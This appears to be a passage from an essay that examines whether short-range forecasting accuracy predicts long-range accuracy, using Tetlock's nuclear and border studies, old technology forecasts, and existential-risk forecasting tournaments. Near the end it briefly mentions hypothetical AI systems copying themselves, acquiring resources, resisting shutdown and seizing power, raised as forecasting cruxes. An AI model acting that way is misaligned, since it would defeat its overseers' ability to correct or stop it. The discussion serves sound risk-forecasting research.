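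Tetlock's experts struggled to beat outsiders from other fields, and they had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They also lost to simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue, and lost badly to statistical models, according to the review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. These results don't show that the experts did no better than random choice. In the earlier example of ten countries, the forecaster comfortably beat a coin flip and still lost to the trend. The popular version of the result is that top pundits did no better than a chimp throwing darts. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which covers a later book by Tetlock, calls this "generally true", but Tetlock and colleagues reject it.

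The same review cites the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the design made random guessing look too good. Tetlock's team chose hard questions and offered only plausible answers. Forecasters couldn't choose absurd ones, such as GDP growth of one million per cent, so even a random guess benefited from the knowledge of economics used to write the options. Caplan's objection applies to the comparison with chance but not to the finding that experts did worse than simple extrapolation.

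The book also contains little evidence about long horizons. Some forecasts were for 10 or 25 years ahead, but by 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Muehlhauser learned from Tetlock that "long-term" in the book mostly means three to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over that period, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from others' descriptions. Tetlock later wrote that there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". He had unscored evidence of his own in two small sets of forecasts from 1988 and 1997.

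### Nuclear weapons and borders

The last of those forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues published the scores in 2024. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The candidates were countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, plus "any terrorist group" as a single entry. A declaration counted only if the country had also carried out a verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country would lose territory to a secession or have its borders redrawn.

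Forecasters classified their own expertise. In 1988, four said that nuclear weapons had taken up a good part of their careers. In 1997, they used a scale whose top two marks Tetlock reserved for people who had written on the subject, and 11 counted as nuclear specialists and nine as specialists on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Tetlock told them to answer zero when a risk seemed closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero.

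The table gives the average Brier scores. The "base rate" forecaster knows in advance how many of the changes will happen, but not where.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | "No change" | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
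| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 10 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists beat simple rules and the generalists by wide margins. Over all horizons, they led the generalists by 0.4 standard deviations (p < 0.001). Both groups were well calibrated, so nearly all of this lead came from discrimination, where the specialists scored 0.046 and the generalists 0.023. At 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a bomb and 9% to the others, compared with 52% and 13% from the generalists.

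Of the specialists' 66 nuclear forecasts with a probability above 50%, 15 were false alarms (23%), compared with 37 of the generalists' 83 (45%). Tetlock's team had expected the reverse, thinking specialists would exaggerate the danger that their careers depend on.

Expertise did not improve forecasts of border changes. Both groups beat the base rate, but in forecasts 25 years ahead, specialists gave the changes that happened an average probability of 37%, slightly below the generalists' 41%. Both groups gave 14% to changes that did not happen. The researchers suggest that building a bomb depends on engineering that specialists understand, while political science has less reliable knowledge of what makes borders change. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so forecasts on other topics would have to confirm it.

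In both subjects and at every horizon, the average of enough forecasts beat both the typical individual and the base rate. Averaging helped most at 25 years. A more complex method of combining forecasts did even better at 5 and 10 years, but the researchers started it from the true frequency of change in each period, which nobody could have known in 1997.

### How fast accuracy fell

Errors grew with the forecast horizon in both subjects. For each additional year ahead, the average Brier score worsened by an estimated 0.002 on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders. More changes happen in 25 years than in five, which raises the base-rate uncertainty in everyone's score, so part of the increase is unrelated to skill.

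Comparing forecasters with the base rate allows for this. Between 5 and 25 years, the base rate's score worsened by about 0.08 on both subjects, while the average score of all forecasters worsened by 0.04 on nuclear weapons and 0.09 on borders. Relative to the base rate, forecasters therefore did better on nuclear weapons as the horizon lengthened and worse on borders. The specialists' skill score on nuclear weapons rose from about zero at five years to about 0.5 at 25, while on borders it fell from about 0.33 to 0.12. The result for borders at 25 years is even weaker on the log score, where lower is better. Both groups averaged 0.51, and the base rate would have scored 0.53.

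Forecasters' measured skill on nuclear questions rose from zero partly because of when changes happened to occur. Only one of the 42 five-year nuclear questions ended in a change, so forecasters had almost no chance to show that they could tell cases that would change from cases that wouldn't.

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to each group's scores and extended it to 100 years. On this projection, nuclear forecasters still beat a coin flip after a century, while border forecasters stop beating it just after 50 years. Each curve is based on three horizons, and even the "no change" rule beats a coin flip at all three. So the projection does not show how long forecasters would beat a sensible baseline.

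### Rescoring against other histories

Critics can say that a forecaster was lucky because history nearly went another way, so Tetlock's team recalculated the scores with some outcomes changed.

Some scoring changes concerned disputed facts. Treating India as a declared nuclear power from before 1993, instead of from its tests in 1998, did not change either group's five-year score. Counting the dispute between China and India as a border change worsened both groups' 25-year scores from 0.15 to 0.17.

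The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if some near misses had happened. They consulted colleagues to find events since 1997 that could plausibly have gone the other way, and found only one nuclear case, Iran getting the bomb. Scoring the forecasts as if it had done so raised the specialists' lead over generalists slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because specialists had worried more about Iran. Assuming a wider arms race, in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also got the bomb, cut the lead to 0.36. When the researchers assumed independence for Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan, border specialists were still about as accurate as generalists.

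A nuclear war by 2022 would have reversed the ranking of the specialists and generalists. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a war at 5% on average within ten years and 11% within 25, while the generalists put it at 13% and 18%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better, with 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. If it had broken out between 2007 and 2022, they would have scored 0.40 and 0.37.

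### Three changes counted ten times

The p-value below 0.001 comes from a paired test on 126 units, made up of 42 questions with three nested horizons each. Each question concerns one candidate, but 19 candidates were on both the 1988 and 1997 lists, so the questions cover only 23 different candidates. Three of the 23 became declared nuclear powers.

| Change of status | Counted in 1988 forecasts | Counted in 1997 forecasts | Times counted |
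|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1998 | 10 and 25 years | not asked | 2 |
| Pakistan, 1998 | 10 and 25 years | 5, 10 and 25 years | 5 |
| North Korea, 2006 | 25 years | 10 and 25 years | 3 |

The paired test assumes that the units are independent, but they are not. A forecaster who gave Pakistan a high rating in 1997 was credited three times for one insight. The effective sample size is therefore well below 126. The next table shows how the nuclear results would change if each lead stayed the same size but the extra units added no information.

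| Comparison | 126 units, as published | 42 questions | 23 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists against generalists | t = 4.50, p < 0.001 | t = 2.60, p = 0.01 | t = 1.92, p = 0.07 |
| Specialists against the base rate | t = 2.44, p = 0.02 | t = 1.41, p = 0.17 | t = 1.04, p = 0.31 |

The last two columns are somewhat too harsh, because a 25-year forecast adds some information to a five-year forecast. But they don't account for links between countries. India tested first in 1998 and Pakistan followed, so seven of the ten counted changes belong to one episode. With a proper correction, the specialists may still lead the generalists, but they probably would not lead the base rate, although that baseline had the benefit of hindsight.

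The specialists' lead over the generalists also depended on a few events. The published averages imply that more than half of the total lead came from the ten units in which a country had tested. Assuming the average forecasts held for each country, the lead would have been about zero if India and Pakistan had not tested, and the generalists would have been ahead if North Korea had not tested either. The researchers did not consider it even moderately plausible that these countries would have refrained from testing, but they made that judgement in 2022, when the outcomes were known.

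Chance is a poor explanation for these forecasts. Both groups gave much higher probabilities to the countries that tested than to the rest, and someone who picked three of the 23 candidates at random would have one chance in 1,771 of naming exactly these three. The study provides much weaker evidence on whether specialists knew more than an attentive newspaper reader. Even if the specialists gave all three countries higher probabilities than the generalists did, that would happen one time in eight if each comparison were a coin toss.

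The researchers anticipated the objection that most of the questions were easy. They report that the specialists still led when they counted only the three countries that tested a nuclear weapon, which they treated as the hard cases. But counting only countries that tested favors anyone who gives higher probabilities, including someone who predicts a bomb for every country. To address this, they added Iran, and then other countries that intelligence agencies were watching in 1997, and the specialists still led. This is a better comparison, though it still includes only three countries that tested a weapon.

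In the 1997 group, the 11 nuclear specialists scored significantly better on average than the 23 generalists, so the gap is unlikely to be due only to who happened to take part. But all 34 people forecast the same quarter-century, so comparing people instead of questions still doesn't show whether specialists would do better in a different period.

The border results need the same correction. They come from 40 questions at three horizons, with nine border changes in 25 years. Ethiopia was involved in three of the nine, and Russia and Serbia in two each. Treating the data as 40 independent units instead of 120 raises the p-value for the specialists' lead over the base rate from 0.007 to 0.12, and for the generalists' lead from 0.02 to 0.17. The finding that expertise did not help also becomes less certain. The 95% interval for the specialists' lead over the generalists runs from −0.40 to 0.24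 standard deviations, which includes the lead of 0.2 that a meliorist might expect. The study therefore can't establish that expertise helps with forecasts about nuclear weapons but not with forecasts about borders, because a few events may have produced the difference.

Tetlock's team acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They call the study small and opportunistic, and say its main value is to start a conversation about better studies. They do not discuss the repeated counting of the three changes.

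### Technology forecasts without probabilities

Technology has a longer record of old predictions, though almost none came with probabilities. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had the list judged in 2002, and Muehlhauser (2016) examined the results in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. In 2013 Fye and colleagues scored a large collection of technology forecasts from many sources. Kott and Perconti (2018) reviewed predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020 in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, and he described the work in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ...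 Fine*.

| Forecasts | Who judged | What counted as right | Share right | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 33 years ahead | Eight experts from industry and universities | An average rating of "good prediction" or better | 45% | None |
| Fye and colleagues' collection, 11 or more years ahead | The researchers | The event came within 30% of the horizon, either side of the predicted year | 14% | A model of random forecasts |
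| Kott and Perconti's 81 military technologies, 20 to 30 years ahead | Ten US Army scientists | A tested prototype, a product on sale or trial use, in any advanced country by 2020 | 76% | None |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, 30 or more years ahead | Arb Research and its contractors | Correct on the judge's reading, leaving out ambiguous cases | 44%, 47% and 32% | None, only a rating of difficulty |

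The range from 14% to 76% is weak evidence of who forecast best, because the judges used such different rules. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have robot scouts by 2020, and the first one went on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as correct. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong, because the scout appeared 15 years before 2020 and their rule allows a gap of only about seven.

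Kott and Perconti made several other choices that affect their score of 76%. They left out predictions too vague to judge, which is reasonable but removes some of the forecasters' failures. They turned cautious statements, such as that a weapon might exist if research went well, into flat claims that it would exist, which gives a forecaster too much blame if the claim fails and too much credit if it succeeds. Where the ten scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing answer rather than an average, giving extra weight to the scientists they considered most knowledgeable. Some predictions on their list also contradict each other. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another predicted that no such guns would be available on the ground or in the air. At most one of these could be right, so the score partly depends on the mix of views they collected.

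Kott and Perconti report a success rate of 89% by a looser measure, which counts any prediction that pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still under way. A prediction could pass even if the weapon it described was 20 years off in 1996 and is still 20 years off. They also point out that nobody in this literature counts the technologies that arrived unpredicted. A forecaster can have a high hit rate by predicting only a few safe things, even while missing everything important.

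In two of the studies, predictions about computing, communications and electronics were right more often than predictions about other technologies. Albright's judges marked about 80% of the computing and communications predictions as correct, and less than half of those in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's list, predictions about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 87%, and predictions about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%. That gap was statistically significant (p = 0.004, or 0.035 with a stricter definition of success), though the test treats 81 overlapping predictions as independent. Albright thinks the computing predictions did better because computing had been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful, which anyone could see in 1967. If he is right, extending the earlier trend in a straight line might have worked as well as asking the forecasters.

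Of the forecasters covered here, Kahn and Wiener came closest to stating their confidence. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion calling each of their 100 innovations highly likely, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. He supports this reading with a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave chances from one in six to five in six, so they must have put the first list above five in six. With 45% of the forecasts right, a probability of 90% on every item gives a Brier score of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. On a milder reading, in which "very likely" meant 65%, the score would be 0.29. Any single probability above 50%, applied to every item, would have scored worse than a coin flip.

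This shows overconfidence but leaves open whether the forecasters had any insight. The list included human hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives in mining, and the pervasive use of computers in business. Nobody asked informed people in 1967 how likely each item was, so we can't tell how good it was to get 45 right. That result would be remarkable if they had given each item a 10% chance, but poor if they had given 60%.

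An advantage of Karnofsky's sample is that he did not choose the three writers for their success as forecasters. He remembered that people speak of a "Big Three" of science fiction, looked up who they were, and used only their non-fiction, for which they were less famous. In about eight weeks, Arb searched 475 files, roughly a third of the writers' non-fiction. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

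| Writer | All predictions: right, wrong, unclear | Difficult ones: right, wrong, unclear | Difficult, technical and dated: right, wrong, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23, 29, 14 | 10, 11, 7 | 5, 1, 4 |
| Clarke | 129, 148, 48 | 14, 10, 4 | 6, 5, 2 |
| Heinlein | 19, 41, 7 | 1, 16, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

Karnofsky judged Asimov's forecasts impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between. He called the overall record "fine", but admits that there is no numerical standard for that label. He had argued publicly that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he uses the result to defend taking such long-range arguments seriously.

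The difficulty rating was meant to replace a baseline. Scorers gave a 1 to predictions that were already common knowledge when the author made them and a 5 to those with no trend to go on, and counted a 4 or 5 as difficult. Difficult predictions should fail more often, but Clarke was right on 58% of his difficult predictions and 47% of all of them, and Asimov also did slightly better on the difficult ones. Either these two writers were at their best on hard questions, or people who know how things turned out cannot easily judge what looked hard in 1964.

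The verdicts are also uncertain. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this as wrong, but a reader of Karnofsky's essay on the forum LessWrong disputed the marking. Jonny Spicer later had a language model score one of Asimov's newspaper articles with Arb's system (*Automating Arb's Big Three Report*). The model's verdicts matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had extracted, after Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer together. If three verdicts in ten can change with the judge, a hit rate of 44% may be weak evidence about whether a writer did better than a coin toss.

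Two smaller cases come closer to a fair test. In 1981, researchers wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care over the next 30 years, and forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts were right. Because half of the predictions were negative, a coin flip is at least a meaningful baseline, and it would get 13 or more right 4.8% of the time. In the second case, other people scored predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for ten and 20 years ahead. About as many of the ten-year predictions were true as false, but false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one in the 20-year set. This is consistent with accuracy falling over longer horizons, although the two sets contained different predictions and the later ones may have been bolder.

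### Why the old record teaches so little

Muehlhauser surveyed old forecasting exercises and reached a similar view. He commissioned a follow-up to the work of Fye and colleagues from Mullins, one of the same researchers, with a plan published in advance. It too was hard to learn from, and neither study's model of random forecasting convinced him. The success rate of random guessing is easy to calculate when a question has three fixed answers, as in Tetlock's work, but a prediction such as "machines will translate speech by 1990" has no set list of alternatives to pick from at random.

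Four of his seven reasons are scoring problems that came up earlier: vague wording, missing data on outcomes, no stated probabilities and no baseline. The other three concern how people made the forecasts.

Forecasters had little reason to try hard. Most of the projects he examined had no plan to check the results, and as far as he could tell, neither the organizers nor the funders of the best-known projects ever checked them. Few projects were tournaments in which several people or methods answered the same questions. A poor record from these projects may therefore show only how people forecast when nobody plans to check their answers.

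The studies also can't show why some forecasts were better than others. When one method does better than another, the people who used it may have been more skilled or had easier questions. To separate the effect of the method from these other factors, researchers would have to assign methods to forecasters at random.

Muehlhauser's last reason is that the study may be less relevant to his colleagues, who knew the results of *Expert Political Judgment*, often started from a base rate and had practised calibration. He doubts that many of Tetlock's experts had done such training. A grant-maker's questions also differ from questions about elections or defence spending. However, a forecaster could use this reason to excuse almost any failure by claiming to have better methods than the people in the study. Someone who uses it should have some forecasting record of their own.

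Tetlock and colleagues' study of nuclear weapons and borders is stronger evidence than all the technology studies combined because it avoids the four scoring problems, even though it includes only three nuclear changes. It shares the other three problems with those studies. Its forecasters were anonymous, hurried and unrewarded, expertise was not randomly assigned, and the questions covered only two subjects.

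### Testing whether skill lasts

More of Tetlock's old forecasts are now due, including some on whether a given state would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon within 25 years. According to Muehlhauser, the acknowledgements in *Expert Political Judgment* give 2026 as the year by which all the forecasts resolve (apart, evidently, from those of nuclear war over 50 and 100 years). Scoring them would add new subjects to the record, which would be more useful than adding countries within the two subjects it already covers, but it may not add many. For the published study, Tetlock's team used only exercises with at least 25 forecasters, at least 25 forecasts from each, and a rate of change between 5% and 25%. The remaining 25-year questions probably come from smaller sets, or from subjects where change was much rarer or more common.

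The existing data could also answer a question that the published comparison leaves open. It shows that specialists as a group led at 10 and 25 years, but not whether the individuals who led early stayed ahead. Correlating each person's 5-year and 25-year scores would not settle this, because Pakistan's test in 1998 counts in both. A researcher can instead work out what each forecaster implied about years 6 to 25 alone. Someone who gave a country 20% within five years and 60% within 25 implied that, if nothing happened in the first five years, the chance for the next 20 was

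(0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 50%

The researcher would rank people by their accuracy over the first five years, then score these implied forecasts on the later events. The 1997 nuclear data have only one event in each period, Pakistan in the first and North Korea in the second. The border data have more, with four changes in the first five years and five afterwards. A strong correlation between early and later accuracy would surprise a Radical Skeptic, but with so few events, a weak one would not favor either side.

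A more decisive test needs periods that do not overlap. Pakistan and North Korea count in both the 1988 and 1997 nuclear forecasts, so the two are not separate trials. If researchers put the same kinds of question to a new group of specialists and generalists today, all the changes counted would be new, and the full results would come in the early 2050s. Researchers could fix the baselines in advance, including a simple rule that uses only whether a country has an active weapons programme and a serious enemy. Forecasters could answer on a finer scale than steps of ten points. If the nuclear specialists again did better than both the generalists and that rule, luck would have to explain their lead in two separate quarter-centuries. If the lead disappeared, the first result would look much more like luck.

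## Whether short-range accuracy shows whose long-range forecasts to trust

Readers who cannot wait until 2050 could find out who has forecast the last few years best and ask what those people expect later. If the accurate forecasters share a view of the distant future that the inaccurate ones reject, that view gains support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, similarly proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because knowing which kinds of forecaster do best on them is "a key input for weighting longer-horizon forecasts". But it adds that extending track records to long-horizon questions "remains an open problem".

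The shortcut depends on four assumptions:

- Short-range scores mostly reflect skill.
- The skill lasts, so that people who forecast well two years ahead also forecast well 50 years ahead.
- The skill carries over from the subjects of the short-range questions to the subject in dispute.
- Accurate forecasters hold their long-range view because of their skill, and would not hold it anyway because of their profession or their friends.

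The correlation between forecasters' scores and their skill at forecasting extinction shrinks with each step between the two. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with short-range skill, short-range skill has the same correlation with long-range skill on the same subjects, and that long-range skill has the same correlation with skill at forecasting extinction. If nothing else connects them, the correlation between scores and skill at forecasting extinction is 0.5³, or about 0.13. Scores would then explain less than 2% of the variation in that skill between forecasters.

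The horizons also differ greatly. Much of the evidence on superforecasters comes from a competition in which questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 has a horizon more than 130 times as long.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed a tournament partly to test whether short-range accuracy shows whose long-range forecasts to trust. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general. The organizers' recruitment form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described planned questions with horizons of under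 three years, ten years, and 30 years or more. The final tournament had 172 questions.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally revised their forecasts after reading another mixed team's arguments. They could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments and, through reciprocal scoring, for predicting other participants' forecasts.

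The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
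| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) says that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but as a ratio, the gap on extinction by nuclear war is almost as wide as the gap on extinction by AI. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in how readily people expect the worst, and only part of it from different views of AI.

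Few participants changed their minds over four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory requires. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range.

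However, someone who correctly foresaw a disaster in the 2060s would show the same pattern, because they would have no reason to expect 2024 to be unusual. The pattern does mean that short-range questions were unlikely to separate the two camps.

The fourth assumption also looks doubtful for this sample. Commenters on FRI's announcement quote figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on risks from AI. Around half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas and would have given high estimates for that reason. Nobody has tested this, but the two groups could differ in their forecasts in this way without differing in skill.

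### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that year and summarized them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would rank around the 3rd percentile. The participants' lead over the public may partly reflect effort, since participants could spend a long time on a question. One recalled in a comment spending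 90 minutes on a single first forecast about pandemics.

Individual participants did not beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and the simple rules do well on both. The same thing happened with the five-year nuclear questions in Tetlock's study, where only one of 42 ended in a change. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the "no change" rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

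The superforecasters earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions, and they had no measurable advantage on the tournament's own questions. This weakens a common argument for preferring their 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, which is that superforecasters have proved their skill and experts have not.

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. The next table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. The median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

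| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models drove all four. If we treat them as a single event, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1, which is typical for one question. Both groups were also wrong in the same direction, though the experts were less wrong.

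Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts' better forecasts may therefore come partly from a general optimism among specialists about their own technology.

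### A correlation near zero

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then checked whether more accurate participants held different views of the long-range risks. It sorted people into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI concludes that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-range estimates are most credible.

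How much this shows depends on how strong a link the study could have detected. Luck in the accuracy scores hides part of any real connection:

Measured correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores due to skill)

In the earlier example of regression to the mean, the assumed standard deviations were 0.02 Brier points for forecasters' true skill and 0.2 for luck on each question. Skill then accounts for 28% of the variation in average scores over 38 independent questions. If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.1, the 38 questions provide only as much information as about eight independent ones, and the share due to skill falls to 7%. The table shows how strong the true correlation between skill and risk estimates must be for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

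| Forecasters with usable scores | 38 independent questions | 38 questions worth eight |
|---|---|---|
| 169 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.53 | no correlation is strong enough |

A correlation above 0.4 between a skill and an opinion would be surprising in any field, so the study could easily have missed a link strong enough to matter to a reader. Suppose skilled forecasters tend to give lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.3. A measured correlation of exactly zero among 169 people would count against this by about 8 to 1 if the questions were independent, but by less than 2 to 1 if they carried only as much information as eight independent questions.

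These numbers depend on assumed values for skill and luck. FRI could replace those assumptions with evidence by randomly splitting the 38 questions into halves and checking whether the same people did well on both. The large gap between participants and the public shows that the scores can detect big differences, but differences among the participants are probably much smaller.

Adding more people would help less than the table suggests, because everyone's forecasts are scored against the same 38 outcomes. The correlations for AI, nuclear war and disease are also not independent tests, since people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to do so for all. An overall accuracy score can also hide opposite results on different subjects. Someone who expected fast change in every technology would have scored better on the AI questions and worse on the climate ones, and could have finished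 near the middle.

A larger study might still test forecasters on the wrong questions. Benchmark scores are relevant to how fast AI improves, but not to whether machines will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, or how well governments would respond. The dispute is over how an unprecedented danger would unfold, and none of the 38 questions required forecasters to judge that.

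### Looking for questions that would change minds

After the tournament, FRI tried to find short-range questions that did bear on the dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics who had all put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The researchers expected the other eleven to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Most of that group were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

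An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
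| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The discussion did little to produce even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited growing attention from governments and the public as the reason. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they still disagreed.

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected, since machines could seize power and leave many people alive. The researchers had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median concerned participant put the probability at 32% and the median sceptic at 1%. The ratio between the groups was smaller for this less extreme outcome, but the gap was still large.

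The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers collected about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for about an hour's work each. For each crux, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their estimate for 2100 if the answer was yes. The researchers calculated what each person's estimate would be after a "no".

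One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

For at least half the people in each group, some question was 5 to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The researchers give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks such a question has a 20% chance of being answered "yes". A yes would lower his estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. A comparable question would move a sceptic's estimate from 1% to either 3.4% or 0.4%, so the two would still disagree whatever the answers.

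The numbers are small partly because of arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates he expects to hold later. So, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, a sceptic at 0.1% can put at most a 10% chance on later moving above 1%. Likewise, a sceptic who ended at 0.12% could put at most a 0.6% chance on ever reaching the concerned group's 20%.

Still, the arithmetic allows for a question that would settle the disagreement by 2030. Suppose both groups agreed that the risk would be 25% if a certain event happened by 2030 and zero if it didn't. If one group gave the event an 80% chance and the other 0.5%, their estimates for 2100 would be 20% and about 0.12%, almost exactly the final medians. The disagreement would then end in 2030. The participants found no such question, so the two groups must mostly expect similar events this decade or disagree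 about what those events would mean for the rest of the century.

Rosenberg and colleagues note that the same event could mean different things to different participants. If an AI system "resisted being shut down", a worried participant might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine an incident that only technically met the definition. The groups also cared about different evidence. The concerned wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations that AI systems seek power or can help make lethal technologies. Economic effects and most measures of AI ability were weak cruxes for both groups. This casts further doubt on the near-zero correlation in the tournament, because its resolved AI questions were largely about abilities.

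The two groups differed most about the decades after 2030. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, and a forecaster's record over two years is weak evidence about whether something will take 20 years or 400.

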